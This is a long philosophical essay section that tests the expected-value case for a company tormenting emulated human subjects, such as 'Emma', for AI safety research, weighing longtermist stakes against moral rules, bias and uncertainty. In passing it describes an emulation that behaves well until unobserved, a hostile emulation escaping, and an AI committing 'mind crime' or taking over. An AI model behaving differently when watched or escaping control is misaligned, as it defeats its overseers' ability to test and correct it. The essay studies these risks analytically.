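The third mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as resources allow. People in rich countries could afford many more children than they have. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Geruso and Spears, in which women eventually have 1.66 children on average and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. He answers the objection that groups with high birth rates will come to dominate the population by arguing that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too. If the projection is right and humanity faces no other dangers, the worked programme gains at most 9 million life-years, less than a thousandth of the harm.

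The worked case also contains the first two mistakes. The calculation multiplies three in a million by a billion years of life on Earth, without allowing for a later catastrophe that could cut those years short.

### Why a dangerous future makes safety less valuable

It seems natural that the more dangerous the world is, the more we should spend on making it safer. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the opposite is often true. In his simplest model, each century is worth a fixed amount *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

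*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If a programme lowers the risk in the present century alone by an amount *a*, say from 20% to 19%, it is worth

*a* × *v* / *r*

A higher risk makes the programme less valuable, because the people it saves will probably die out soon anyway.

For the worked programme, *a* is three in a million. If 8 billion people are alive throughout each century, *v* is 8 × 10¹¹ life-years. At a risk of 20% a century, the gain is 1.2 × 10⁷ life-years, and the harm is more than 800 times the gain. The gain equals the harm only if the risk is about one in 4,000 a century.

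Later centuries might be worth more than ours. If people settle the stars at a steady speed in every direction, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time. The table gives the worked programme's gain divided by its harm under the growth formulas in *High risk, low reward*.

| Value of the *N*th century, compared with ours | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
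| The same | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| *N* times as much | 0.006 | 0.6 | 60 |
| *N*² times as much | 0.05 | 59 | 60,000 |
| *N*³ times as much | 0.7 | 8,800 | 90 million |

At 20%, the programme does more harm than good even with cubic growth. Thorstad also doubts that growth this fast could start soon, and any delay lowers the estimated benefit further.

Longtermists who fear the present century usually expect the danger to pass. *High risk, low reward* calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis and illustrates it with an example. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend and would probably live long and happily afterwards, you should spend a lot on protection. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you should enjoy the time you had.

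If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, the worked programme's gain is about a fifth of the harm. If the later risk is 0.01%, the gain is twice the harm, but it drops to a third of the harm if the dangerous period also lasts ten centuries. The argument therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is close to zero.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect existential risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. He replies that a single country contains over 15% of the world's people, so if it cared about everyone's safety instead of only its own citizens', the importance it gave to existential risk would rise by a factor of less than seven. Even for a country with 5%, the factor is only twenty. Another reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more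 on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction fear new technology, and that it assumes societies will spend their money optimally. He also doubts that settling other planets would help soon enough. It would protect against asteroids, which rarely strike two planets at once, but a hostile AI that could conquer Earth could probably reach Mars.

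However, a footnote sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting one capable authority in charge of preventing catastrophes. This omission matters a lot for research on emulated subjects, because the company can claim that if AI goes well, humanity will survive this century and be much safer in later ones.

Longtermists need not be confident about any of this. A commenter on a post by Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks there is at least a 5% chance that we are in a short dangerous period. In the commenter's example, the risk is 10% in each of ten centuries and one in a million after that. With a billion people on Earth, the worked programme gains about 1.2 × 10¹¹ life-years in this scenario. Even if every other scenario is worth nothing, its expected gain is 5% of that, or just over half the harm. With 8 billion people, the expected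 gain is almost five times the harm. (The commenter's own sum seems to contain a slip, since the inputs give about 390,000 lives saved, not 1.4 million.) For a future on Earth, then, small changes in the assumptions can determine whether the gain exceeds the harm in the corrected calculation.

The possibility of emulated people is a stronger reply to these corrections. On Bostrom's figures, the Sun alone could support 10²⁷ emulated life-years per century, so nobody would have to leave the solar system. Even if the risk stays at 20% a century forever, the programme's expected gain exceeds the harm as long as humanity finishes building the computers within about 12,500 years. The population projections don't lower this estimate either, because the number of emulated people need not depend on anyone wanting children. Thorstad points out that people could program digital minds to value expansion,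 and that such minds might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. The corrections can therefore reduce the expected benefit of many biological futures to an ordinary size, but the expected benefit of an emulated future stays astronomical unless one is extremely confident that nobody will build it.

### Influence that fades

An action can also matter less over time because later events cancel its effects. Tarsney has modelled this, and Thorstad describes the model. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One gives people 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years, after which people settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected benefit of the second is

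*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v*ₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, *v*ₛ is the yearly value of life around each settled star, *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled after *t* years and *r* is the yearly chance of an event that wipes out the difference, such as a later extinction. The last factor is the chance that the influence has survived for *t* years. If *r* is 1% a century, it is 37% after 10,000 years and less than 0.005% after 100,000 years.

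Tarsney finds that spending on survival is better if the risk of such an event is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks people would settle the stars more slowly, because a colony would have little reason to send settlers onwards until its own planet was crowded. If each step of about five light-years takes a thousand years, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

The worked programme's claimed increase in the chance of survival is much larger than Tarsney's, so its benefit can fade more before the harm exceeds it. In the same model, the gain exceeds the harm if the later risk is below about 5% a century at Tarsney's speed of settlement, or about 0.5% at Thorstad's. Many people would accept the first condition, but fewer would accept the second. Neither version of the model includes emulated people.

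### The optimizer's curse

So far this report has accepted the figure of three in a million, although it is the product of three guesses. Guesses cause a special problem when people use them to choose between options.

Suppose a company considers ten programmes, each of which would really cut existential risk by one in a million. Each of its estimates is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is too high. The company will choose a programme with a high estimate, and will almost certainly get a tenth of the benefit it expects, even though none of the estimators is biased towards a high answer. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse*. People who choose the option that looks best tend to choose one they have overrated, and the effect gets stronger as the estimates get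 less reliable and the options more numerous.

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected without it. Suppose that safety programmes of this cost typically cut existential risk by one in a billion, give or take a factor of ten, and that estimates like the memo's are typically off by a factor of a hundred. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate then gets a fifth of the weight and the typical programme gets the rest. The best single guess falls from three in a million to about five in a billion. The average, which expected value depends on, is higher, at about four in 100 million, because an error upwards adds more than an equally likely error downwards takes away. With a future of 10¹⁸ life-years, the programme's expected gain drops from 300 times the harm to four times.

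These inputs are only illustrative, and a longtermist could reasonably start from a higher expectation. The correction also leaves the largest estimate enormous, since four in 100 million of 10⁵⁴ life-years is still 4 × 10⁴⁶ life-years. The curse affects harmless programmes too, so it doesn't simply favour doing nothing.

But it does affect the choice between a harmful programme and a harmless one. A company that minds hurting its subjects will choose the harmful programme only if its estimated benefit is higher, and the higher estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. In the earlier comparison, harmless spending cut existential risk by one in a million and the harmful programme cut it by three in a million. These estimates are so rough that the extra two in a million could easily be an error, and the subjects would suffer even if it were.

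Philosophers have only recently started to correct these calculations, which is another reason to distrust them. Thorstad suggests that if several published estimates left out three important factors, they have probably left out others. That would be a reason to trust the result less, whether the missing factors would raise or lower it.

### How the harm grows with computing power

The harm to emulated subjects is roughly the number of copies, times their speed, times the calendar time they run for, times how bad each subjective year is. Experiments on biological people soon reach limits on the first two. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software does not have these limits, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. They think it likely that digital minds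 could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and that subjective time is the right measure of how much such a mind gains from living longer. It seems equally right for measuring how much it suffers. Up to a point, doubling the speed takes about twice as much hardware, so the total number of subjective years depends mainly on how much computing power the company buys, whether it runs more copies or faster ones.

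This exposes an inconsistency in the worked case, which takes its benefit from a 2026 memo and its harm from a story set around 2080. On the memo's figures for speed and hardware, ten billion subjective years would take at least 20 trillion H100 chips running for a year. If an H100 costs two dollars an hour, the programme's $100 million buys less than three subjective years. So on today's hardware the company could not cause harm on anything like that scale, and a calculation that counted only people alive today would already favour the programme.

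Computing power would have to become more than three billion times cheaper before the company could afford Emma's ten billion years of tests. Testing can't reduce existential risk by more than the total risk, which might be 5%, but the company could run more subjects on every additional chip. If it always tests its emulations as thoroughly as it can afford to, it will cause more and more harm as computing gets cheaper, while the benefit levels off.

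Life-years may also be the wrong unit. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead companies to frequently delete outdated minds and replace them with better ones, so huge numbers of digital minds might be deleted early when they could have had long lives. They note that if death is bad in itself, this adds to the harm per year lived. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind runs copies of Emma only long enough to solve one part of a problem. If all ten billion subjective years of tests used copies that each ran for an hour, there would be about 88 trillion deletions. The harm would exceed the programme's gain from a billion years of life on Earth if each deletion were as bad as losing 13 days of good life. People who think a copy survives as long as a nearly identical one is still running will not count most of these deletions as deaths. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact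 copy is a new person.

A subjective year could be much worse than any human year. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason why our worst pains are more intense than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, and no single meal or mating improves those chances as much per second, so natural selection favoured pain from injuries that is more intense than the pleasure of eating or mating. Engineers could build minds without this limit on pleasure, and they might also create misery outside the human range. If so, the ratio of 300 that some people would accept for torture need not be the maximum. But the same reasoning makes the future more valuable, because its inhabitants could be much happier than we are.

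In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of harm *mind crime*, meaning the mistreatment of conscious or otherwise morally important minds inside a computer. In his example, a superintelligent AI simulates trillions of conscious people to study human psychology, exposes them to different situations and destroys them once they are no longer useful. Unlike most AI disasters that people imagine, this one could happen entirely within the machine, where nobody would notice.

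Bostrom discussed mind crime as one way the development of advanced AI could go terribly wrong. The company in the worked case would deliberately commit mind crime in the name of safety, though he hoped safety research would prevent it. The company might also harm minds it doesn't know about, because a capable emulation or AI that it was testing could run simulations of its own. An estimate that counts only the official subjects would leave out that harm.

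### Doubt about consciousness cancels out

Doubt about whether emulations matter morally did not change the result for Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ life-years, because those lives are emulated too. The same is true at any level of doubt. Let *c* be the probability that emulations matter, *H* the harm if they do, *p* the cut in existential risk and *V* the value of a future full of emulations if they matter. The expected harm is *c* × *H* and the expected gain is *p* × *c* × *V*. The ratio is

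(*p* × *c* × *V*) / (*c* × *H*) = *p* × *V* / *H*

and *c* has disappeared.

This defeats the excuse that the subjects probably do not matter, but it does not protect them, because the calculation still favours the programme. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They expressly apply it to emulations, and caution only that minds very different from ours may need different treatment. The principle directly rules out counting future emulations while leaving out Emma.

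The company could reply that *c* need not be the same on both sides. Future people might understand consciousness much better and fill the universe only with minds they know to be conscious, whereas an early, crude emulation might not be. Suppose computers can support consciousness, future minds will almost certainly have it, and the subjects have a 10% chance of having it. The ratio of gain to harm is then ten times what the formula gives. This objection is fair, but a factor of ten matters little when the ratio is already 10³⁸, and the objection becomes weaker as emulations improve. The emulations most useful for safety research are probably those that work most like a human brain, which are also the most likely to be conscious.

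If only biological lives count towards the future, *c* does not cancel. Doubt about whether emulations matter then favours the company, because it lowers the expected harm but not the expected gain. With a billion people on Earth for a billion years, the gain is 300 times the harm if emulations certainly matter and 30,000 times the harm if there is a 1% chance that they do. But the company is then relying again on the kind of future that Thorstad's corrections reduce most. If only 30 billion more people will ever be born, the programme passes only if the chance that emulations matter is below about 0.1%, and Bradley and Saad consider anything under 1% unreasonable for an emulation like Emma.

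The company can therefore count emulations in both the benefit and the harm, which keeps the estimated benefit astronomical, or in neither, which leaves only the smaller and more disputed benefit of a biological future. If it counts them in both, its argument requires those future emulated lives to be good.

### If the research makes future lives worse

A programme that harms emulations might affect how people treat emulations later. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a formula for combining such an effect with the effect on survival. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for doing nothing special. The value of the action is

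(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from making survival more likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the future better or worse if humanity survives.

The essay applies this to a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5% at all times. Someone seeking only to minimise existential risk would choose this government, but the expected value of the future is 99% of its full value without the government and 95% with it.

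For the worked programme, let *V* be the value of a future full of good emulated lives, and let *q* be the amount by which the research raises the overall chance of a future where those lives are as bad as they would have been good. The existential impact is 0.000003 × *V*. A change from good to equally bad lives takes the value from +*V* to −*V*, a loss of 2*V*, so the trajectory impact is −2*q* × *V*. The programme does more harm than good if

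2*q* > 0.000003, or *q* > 1.5 in a million

*V* cancels here as well, so the company cannot answer the objection by claiming that the future is even larger. If the future holds 10⁵⁴ life-years, and the research has a two-in-a-million chance of making emulations' lives terrible, the expected loss is on the order of 10⁴⁸ life-years. The suffering of subjects such as Emma barely changes that total.

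*Beyond Existential Risk* lists the first legal and moral framework for digital beings among the things that could shape the future indefinitely. In one of the essay's examples, a group gives an AI system the job of enforcing a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with its original version to check that its goals had not changed. If people divide up space soon afterwards, the groups that control the first settlements might keep them permanently, because a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer. According to the essay, some kind of permanent lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

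Bradley and Saad argue that early decisions about emulations in particular might last. Creating and aligning a digital mind takes vastly more computing power than running it, so a company could sell huge numbers of copies soon after finishing the first. The way it treated the first one might then become normal practice before anybody had time to object. In their story, special editions of Emma go to armies and totalitarian regimes.

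There is no direct evidence for these arguments, since nobody has yet made an emulation. History offers only loose comparisons. Slavery was common for thousands of years and is now illegal everywhere, so an old and profitable practice can be outlawed. Such practices can also continue, as farmers still keep billions of animals in conditions that many people consider cruel. Abuse sometimes leads to better rules. After the Second World War, the judges who convicted Nazi doctors at Nuremberg set out principles for experiments on humans, beginning with consent. The United States passed a law to protect research subjects in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. None of these cases involved a technology that could make a norm permanent, which is the main reason to think that emulations might be different.

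The precedent argument is speculative, as a defender of the programme can object, but no more so than the memo's three guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people's treatment of digital minds becomes permanently fixed this century, a 1% chance that the company's programme determines what that treatment is, and a 1% chance that the resulting lives are as bad as they would otherwise have been good. The product is ten in a million, almost seven times the threshold. Nobody should trust these guesses, but a company that accepts the memo's guesses needs a reason to reject these.

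The company could argue that cruel research might improve the future by causing a scandal that leads to strict protections. It would then have to subtract the chance of this outcome from the chance that the research makes the future worse. But a scandal requires exposure, and the company has good reasons to keep its methods secret, while its employees can take the same methods to their next employer. The company could also argue that preventing an AI catastrophe might spare digital minds from suffering, since an AI that took over might treat its own workers terribly. If the future after a catastrophe would be as bad as the alternative would be good, the programme's existential impact doubles, and the threshold rises to three in a million.

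The best objection is that extinction is permanent, but future people can repeal a law or abandon a custom. If the bad treatment lasted for only a thousandth of the future before reformers ended it, the threshold would be a thousand times higher, at 0.15%. Later extinction would not raise the threshold in the same way, because it would cut short the good years that the programme makes possible as well as the bad ones that it risks. So the reversal depends on whether early practices become locked in. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes a plausible case that they could, and a threshold of 1.5 in a million is very low, but the argument doesn't establish that cruelty is more likely than reform to become locked in.

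The same effect gives research that treats emulations well a benefit that the worked case left out. The harmless spending of $100 million described earlier cut existential risk by one in a million. If some of that money went to humane research on emulations, and the example set by that research also lowered the chance of a future full of miserable emulations by one in a million, the spending's total value would be three in a million times *V*. That equals the value of the harmful programme before subtracting the damage from its own example.

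## Why a fallible consequentialist should not act on the calculation

A consequentialist who accepted every number in the worked case could still have good reasons not to run the programme. Many consequentialists think that people who choose each act by estimating its consequences bring about worse results than people who mostly follow ordinary moral rules. If they are right, a company that wants the best results should follow the rule against tormenting people, even when its calculation favours breaking it.

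### Judging acts and choosing them

This argument separates a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. An investor's standard might be the highest return. But most people who try to pick the best shares do worse than a fund that buys the whole market, so that investor should usually buy the fund. Consequentialism is also a standard, and consequentialists may use any decision procedure that tends to produce good results.

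Naive consequentialists use their standard of right action as a decision procedure. They choose the act whose direct consequences they estimate to be best, without allowing for error, bias or side effects. Sophisticated consequentialists adopt whatever rules, habits and ways of thinking they expect to work out best. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, a husband looks after his wife out of love, without working out whether his time would do more good elsewhere, but he would change his way of life if he became convinced that it made the world worse.

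Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, a blog post written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, lists Railton's theory among several refined versions of consequentialism. Its complaint is that people outside universities usually pick up the crude version. The post quotes the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who thinks that utilitarians always blame disasters such as coercive eugenics on misguided followers or false beliefs rather than on utilitarian thinking itself.

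In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles we learned when young, such as not lying and not hurting people. At the critical level, we use all the facts we can get to work out which principles are best and what to do when they conflict. An imaginary archangel who knew everything and had no selfish bias would need only the critical level. Humans are short of time and information and are good at fooling themselves, so Hare thought we should mostly stay at the intuitive level.

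Hare also applied his view to slavery. He imagined an island where well-treated slaves are happier than the free people on a poor island nearby, and admitted that a utilitarian would have to keep slavery there. But he thought real slave owners almost never behave so well, because people with that much power over others abuse it. He concluded that we should keep our horror of slavery, even though it would lead to the wrong choice on the island.

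A critic of the programme can similarly reply that torment really saves the future only in philosophers' examples. This reply is weaker for emulations than for slavery, because a company could create unprecedented conditions in which the victims cannot escape, remember or tell anyone.

### Trusting one's own sum

The critic therefore needs to show that the company's calculation is likely to be wrong, and one reason to think so is that the people doing it benefit from the result. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of their group, and then to use it for themselves. He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. He concludes that people who know this about themselves should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even if doing so *would* benefit the tribe. He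 writes "would" instead of "seems to" because people would reply that in their own case the benefit is real.

The evolutionary story is speculative, but the bias itself has better support. In experiments in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same lawsuit file, and those assigned to the plaintiff's side predicted a larger award than those assigned to the defendant's. The company's staff are in a similar position. They earn their salaries from the programme, the company sells the finished emulation, and they are among the people it might save from extinction, while other minds suffer if they are wrong.

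LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* defines the term as a rule not to do something even when you believe it is right. Yudkowsky's reason for adopting such rules is that, for some acts, a mistake is much more likely than a real exception. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand proposals to torment captives for the greater good would do more good than harm, and that the staff's calculations approve 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 proposals, the staff would approve 90 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so a programme they approve would have less than a 2% chance of doing more good than harm.

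The staff could include the 2% in their calculation. Yudkowsky replies that people's reasoning about their own bias may also be biased. He has noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules.

But even a correction that the staff made honestly might not protect the subjects. With a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, the gain was 300 times the harm. If only the 2% of approvals that are right gain anything, the expected gain is still about five times the harm, and with 10⁵⁴ life-years at stake the correction makes no practical difference. The case for the injunction therefore depends on mistaken programmes being dangerous as well as useless. If one in 55 of them raised existential risk by as much as a good programme lowers it, the expected gain would disappear. That is quite plausible, since a badly run programme might let a hostile emulation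 escape, as Shulman feared, or speed up the development of unsafe AI.

Yudkowsky doubts that an injunction should hold in every possible situation. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs killed 18 people by sinking a ferry carrying heavy water that German scientists wanted for nuclear research. Yudkowsky thinks Germany would probably not have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to criticise the saboteurs. A defender of the programme could ask for the same leniency, but the saboteurs were risking their own lives and had no commercial interest in the outcome.

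Yudkowsky also restricts the rule to humans. He would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI, with accurate estimates and no tendency to be corrupted by power, killed one person to save five. The rule would still apply to emulated researchers, since a faithful copy of a human brain would have the same biases. The company might ask an AI instead, but it would first have to know that the AI's estimates were accurate and its motives good, which safety research is supposed to find out.

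### Secrecy and trust

Another reason for keeping moral rules is that other people rely on them. The LessWrong page gives the example of a priest who might think it best to go to the police when someone confesses to planning a murder. But a would-be murderer confesses only because he expects the priest to keep silent, so if priests were known to make exceptions, there would be no confession to report.

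Effective altruists often argue that people who do wrong for the greater good usually get found out and damage their cause. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* points out a weakness in this argument. If the act is wrong because of how others will react, then someone who expects to keep it secret can easily decide it is not so bad.

Harm to emulated minds is much easier to keep secret than harm to humans. Human victims can testify, have relatives who ask questions, and carry injuries that a doctor can examine. A company can erase an emulation's memory, restore it from a copy saved before the tests, or delete it. It can also automate the tests so that no staff have to watch. OpenMind erased Emma's memory every time she made a wrong choice, so she could not have complained to the next engineer.

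Some problems would remain. The engineers who designed the tests would still know about them, and the company needs people who are willing to have their brains scanned. If those people have heard rumours about the tests, their emulations will remember the rumours even if the company erases everything that happened after the scan. Such an emulation might suspect that every opportunity to escape is a trap and behave well until it is sure that nobody is watching. The company would then have tormented its subjects and learned little.

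If the secret gets out, how much the lost trust matters depends on what it leads to. Suppose that a scandal makes donors withdraw $10 billion from bednets. At about $4,000 to save a life, 2.5 million more people die, which is a loss of 125 million life-years if each would have lived another 50 years. This is a terrible loss, but if people live on Earth for a billion years, the programme's expected gain is 24,000 times larger. With astronomical stakes, the expected gain outweighs a finite loss of trust just as it outweighs the subjects' suffering.

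A scandal that raises existential risk could cancel the harmful programme's advantage over harmless spending, however large the future is. That advantage was two in a million, which another $200 million of harmless safety work would also achieve. If the scandal were certain, it would cancel the advantage by driving $200 million away from such work. If there is only a 5% chance that the public finds out, the scandal would have to drive away $4 billion. Losses of that size are possible, since the Prindle Institute's article puts the fortune of FTX's founder, most of it promised to good causes, at about $10.5 billion before the exchange failed.

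This is the best argument from trust, but a determined company could hide the programme better. If it reduced the chance of discovery to 0.1%, the scandal would have to drive away $200 billion for the argument to hold. A company that avoids cruelty only for fear of scandal therefore has a strong reason to silence its staff, and the more successfully it does so, the better the programme looks in its calculation.

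### One optimist among several companies

If several companies can run the programme and each decides for itself, it will go ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them approves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even if everyone is unselfish and nobody's estimates are biased towards action. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do so in 1859. He reportedly said a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

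The optimizer's curse affects one company choosing among many programmes, whereas the unilateralist's curse affects many companies judging one programme. If *N* companies judge independently, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful programme for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For example, suppose the programme's true gain is only a tenth of the harm, and the companies' estimates of the gain are typically off by a factor of ten, as often too low as too high. A company approves the programme if its estimate is more than ten times too high. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a company approves it is 16%. The table also gives results for estimates that are typically off by a factor of a hundred.

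| Who decides | Chance that the programme runs, estimates off by a factor of 10 | Estimates off by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 16% | 31% |
| Any one of five companies | 58% | 84% |
| Any one of twenty companies | 97% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five companies | 3% | 17% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should do so less often, by just enough to remove the excess. They could share their evidence, vote, or demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where projects' true values vary about as much as the errors in judging them, a person who alone can act should do so whenever the estimate is above zero, but if four people can act, each should wait for an estimate at least as large as a typical error.

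Researchers have held back in this way before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they resumed under guidelines set at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

A vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If all five companies took their estimate from the same memo, they would all repeat its errors. A vote also cannot help the subjects if every company counts 10⁵⁴ future life-years, because each would then put the gain at about 10³⁸ times the harm and vote for the programme.

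The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mention that everyone affected might be included, but leave the question open. In this case that would include the subjects, who would presumably vote against. But the company could create thousands of copies of an emulation that it had trained to agree. If possible future people also had votes, the 10¹⁶ who might live on Earth over a billion years would outvote everyone alive, so their number would decide the vote, as it does in the argument from the stakes.

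The curse also applies to anyone who can stop a project alone, such as an employee who leaks the programme to a newspaper. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear whether their principle would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues explain that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. They also suggest that Ellsberg's leak might pass if outsiders had a vote. The employee's leak probably would too, but if only insiders voted, the principle would rule out the leak and so protect the company.

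### Not knowing what to maximise

These reasons all assume that the company knows what is good and might only miscalculate how to achieve it. In September 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, warned that maximising anything is perilous unless you are very sure you are maximising the right thing. Someone who cares about only one goal will sacrifice everything else for it, and some of what they sacrifice may matter in ways they do not see. Karnofsky thought nobody really knows what doing the most good means, and he hoped moderation and respect for other views would keep effective altruists out of trouble. The scientist Michael Nielsen notes that the usual definitions of effective altruism are "inherently maximizing" and that many effective altruists back away from that in practice.

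Acting on the calculation is dangerous because the worked programme does far more good than harm if future people count, and far more harm than good if they don't. A moderate company would avoid an act that is monstrous on one view, but a maximiser would object that moderation could lose 10⁴⁸ life-years. The company therefore needs a way to decide what to do when it is unsure which moral theory is true.

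One method applies expected value to moral theories themselves. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an act. The company multiplies the choiceworthiness of an act under each theory by its credence in that theory (its degree of belief that the theory is true) and adds up the results:

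the sum of *c*(*t*) × *W*ₜ(*a*) over all theories *t*

where *c*(*t*) is the credence in theory *t* and *W*ₜ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* under that theory.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate fanaticism with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is an even chance that four people are in the room on the left. A utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, because going left saves two people on average. A theory with a very strong duty to rescue someone in plain danger scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The robot is 99% confident in the utilitarian theory, but weighting the scores by confidence gives about −101 for the left and −12 for the right, so it goes right. They prove that, for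 any set of theories, you could add others with as little credence as you like whose larger numbers would decide the ranking.

Suppose the company has 99% credence in a theory on which tormenting the subjects is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ life-years, 100,000 times the harm counted so far, and 1% credence in consequentialism with the total view. If the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years, the company spares the subjects by a wide margin. If the future holds 10⁵⁴, consequentialism contributes 3 × 10⁴⁶ life-years and the company runs the programme. But if the company has any credence in a theory on which torment is infinitely bad, it must never run the programme, or take any other action that might torment somebody. Either way, the theory with the largest numbers determines the decision, even if the company hardly believes it. The method also assumes that wrongness can be measured on a common scale across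 theories, which is doubtful.

Szabo and colleagues propose leaving out extreme verdicts. In one of their methods, the company ignores the theories that rate an act highest and lowest, up to a total credence of, say, 10% at each end, and averages the rest. A theory with 1% credence then drops out and the company spares the subjects, but if the company has 15% credence in the total view, that view stays in and its ratings again determine the result. Their other method uses the median rating. This avoids fanaticism completely, but any theory with more than half the credence then determines the verdict, however high the stakes are under the others. Szabo and colleagues prefer a compromise between the two methods.

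Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament instead, though he considered the metaphor only roughly right. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and they bargain and vote. A majority could overrule everyone else, so Bostrom has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives them a reason to bargain with small parties, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour actually holding a lottery with those chances.

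A moral parliament protects the subjects better than any sum of choiceworthiness. Suppose that 85 delegates think torment is almost never permissible and 15 accept the total view. The 15 cannot win by arguing that the future is larger, because their number of seats depends only on credence. If a lottery weighted by seats settled the matter, they would have a 15% chance of getting the programme. The others could instead offer them $300 million of harmless safety research, which on Greaves and MacAskill's figures would cut existential risk by as much as the programme. Both sides should prefer that deal to the lottery.

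The parliament works less well when the parties have nothing to trade. If tormenting the subjects were the only way to reduce existential risk, the larger party would win a simple vote whether the future held a million lives or 10⁵². That seems too insensitive to the stakes, even to many people who dislike fanaticism. The parliament's decisions are also only as good as the beliefs the company uses to assign seats. A company founded by convinced longtermists might give 90 of its 100 seats to the total view, and its parliament would approve the programme.

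### Whether a committee would do better

The company could try to answer all these worries by handing the decision to a committee whose members have no financial interest in the result. They would hear critics, correct the estimates for the optimizer's curse, account for the risks of scandal and escape, and vote. These conditions resemble those under which Hare recommended critical thinking.

If a committee's five members made independent errors like those of the five companies, it would wrongly approve a harmful programme only about 3% of the time. But the company might choose which committee to ask. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing good institutions, and that several competing institutions would do it better than one central authority. Competition should help emulations that can move to a place that treats them better,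 but Emma could not leave. If the company could apply to twenty independent committees like this one, the chance that at least one would wrongly approve is about 47%. The unilateralist's curse would then apply to the committees. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem with national laws, since the most permissive country can allow what all the others forbid.

Even a single honest committee may approve the programme, and if it has allowed for error, bias and side effects and still finds an enormous expected gain, nobody can fairly call its decision naive. The reasons for distrusting one's own calculation are good reasons not to run the programme secretly, alone or for profit, but they do not show that a careful group must refuse. With Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ life-years in the calculation, no ordinary allowance for error would change the answer.

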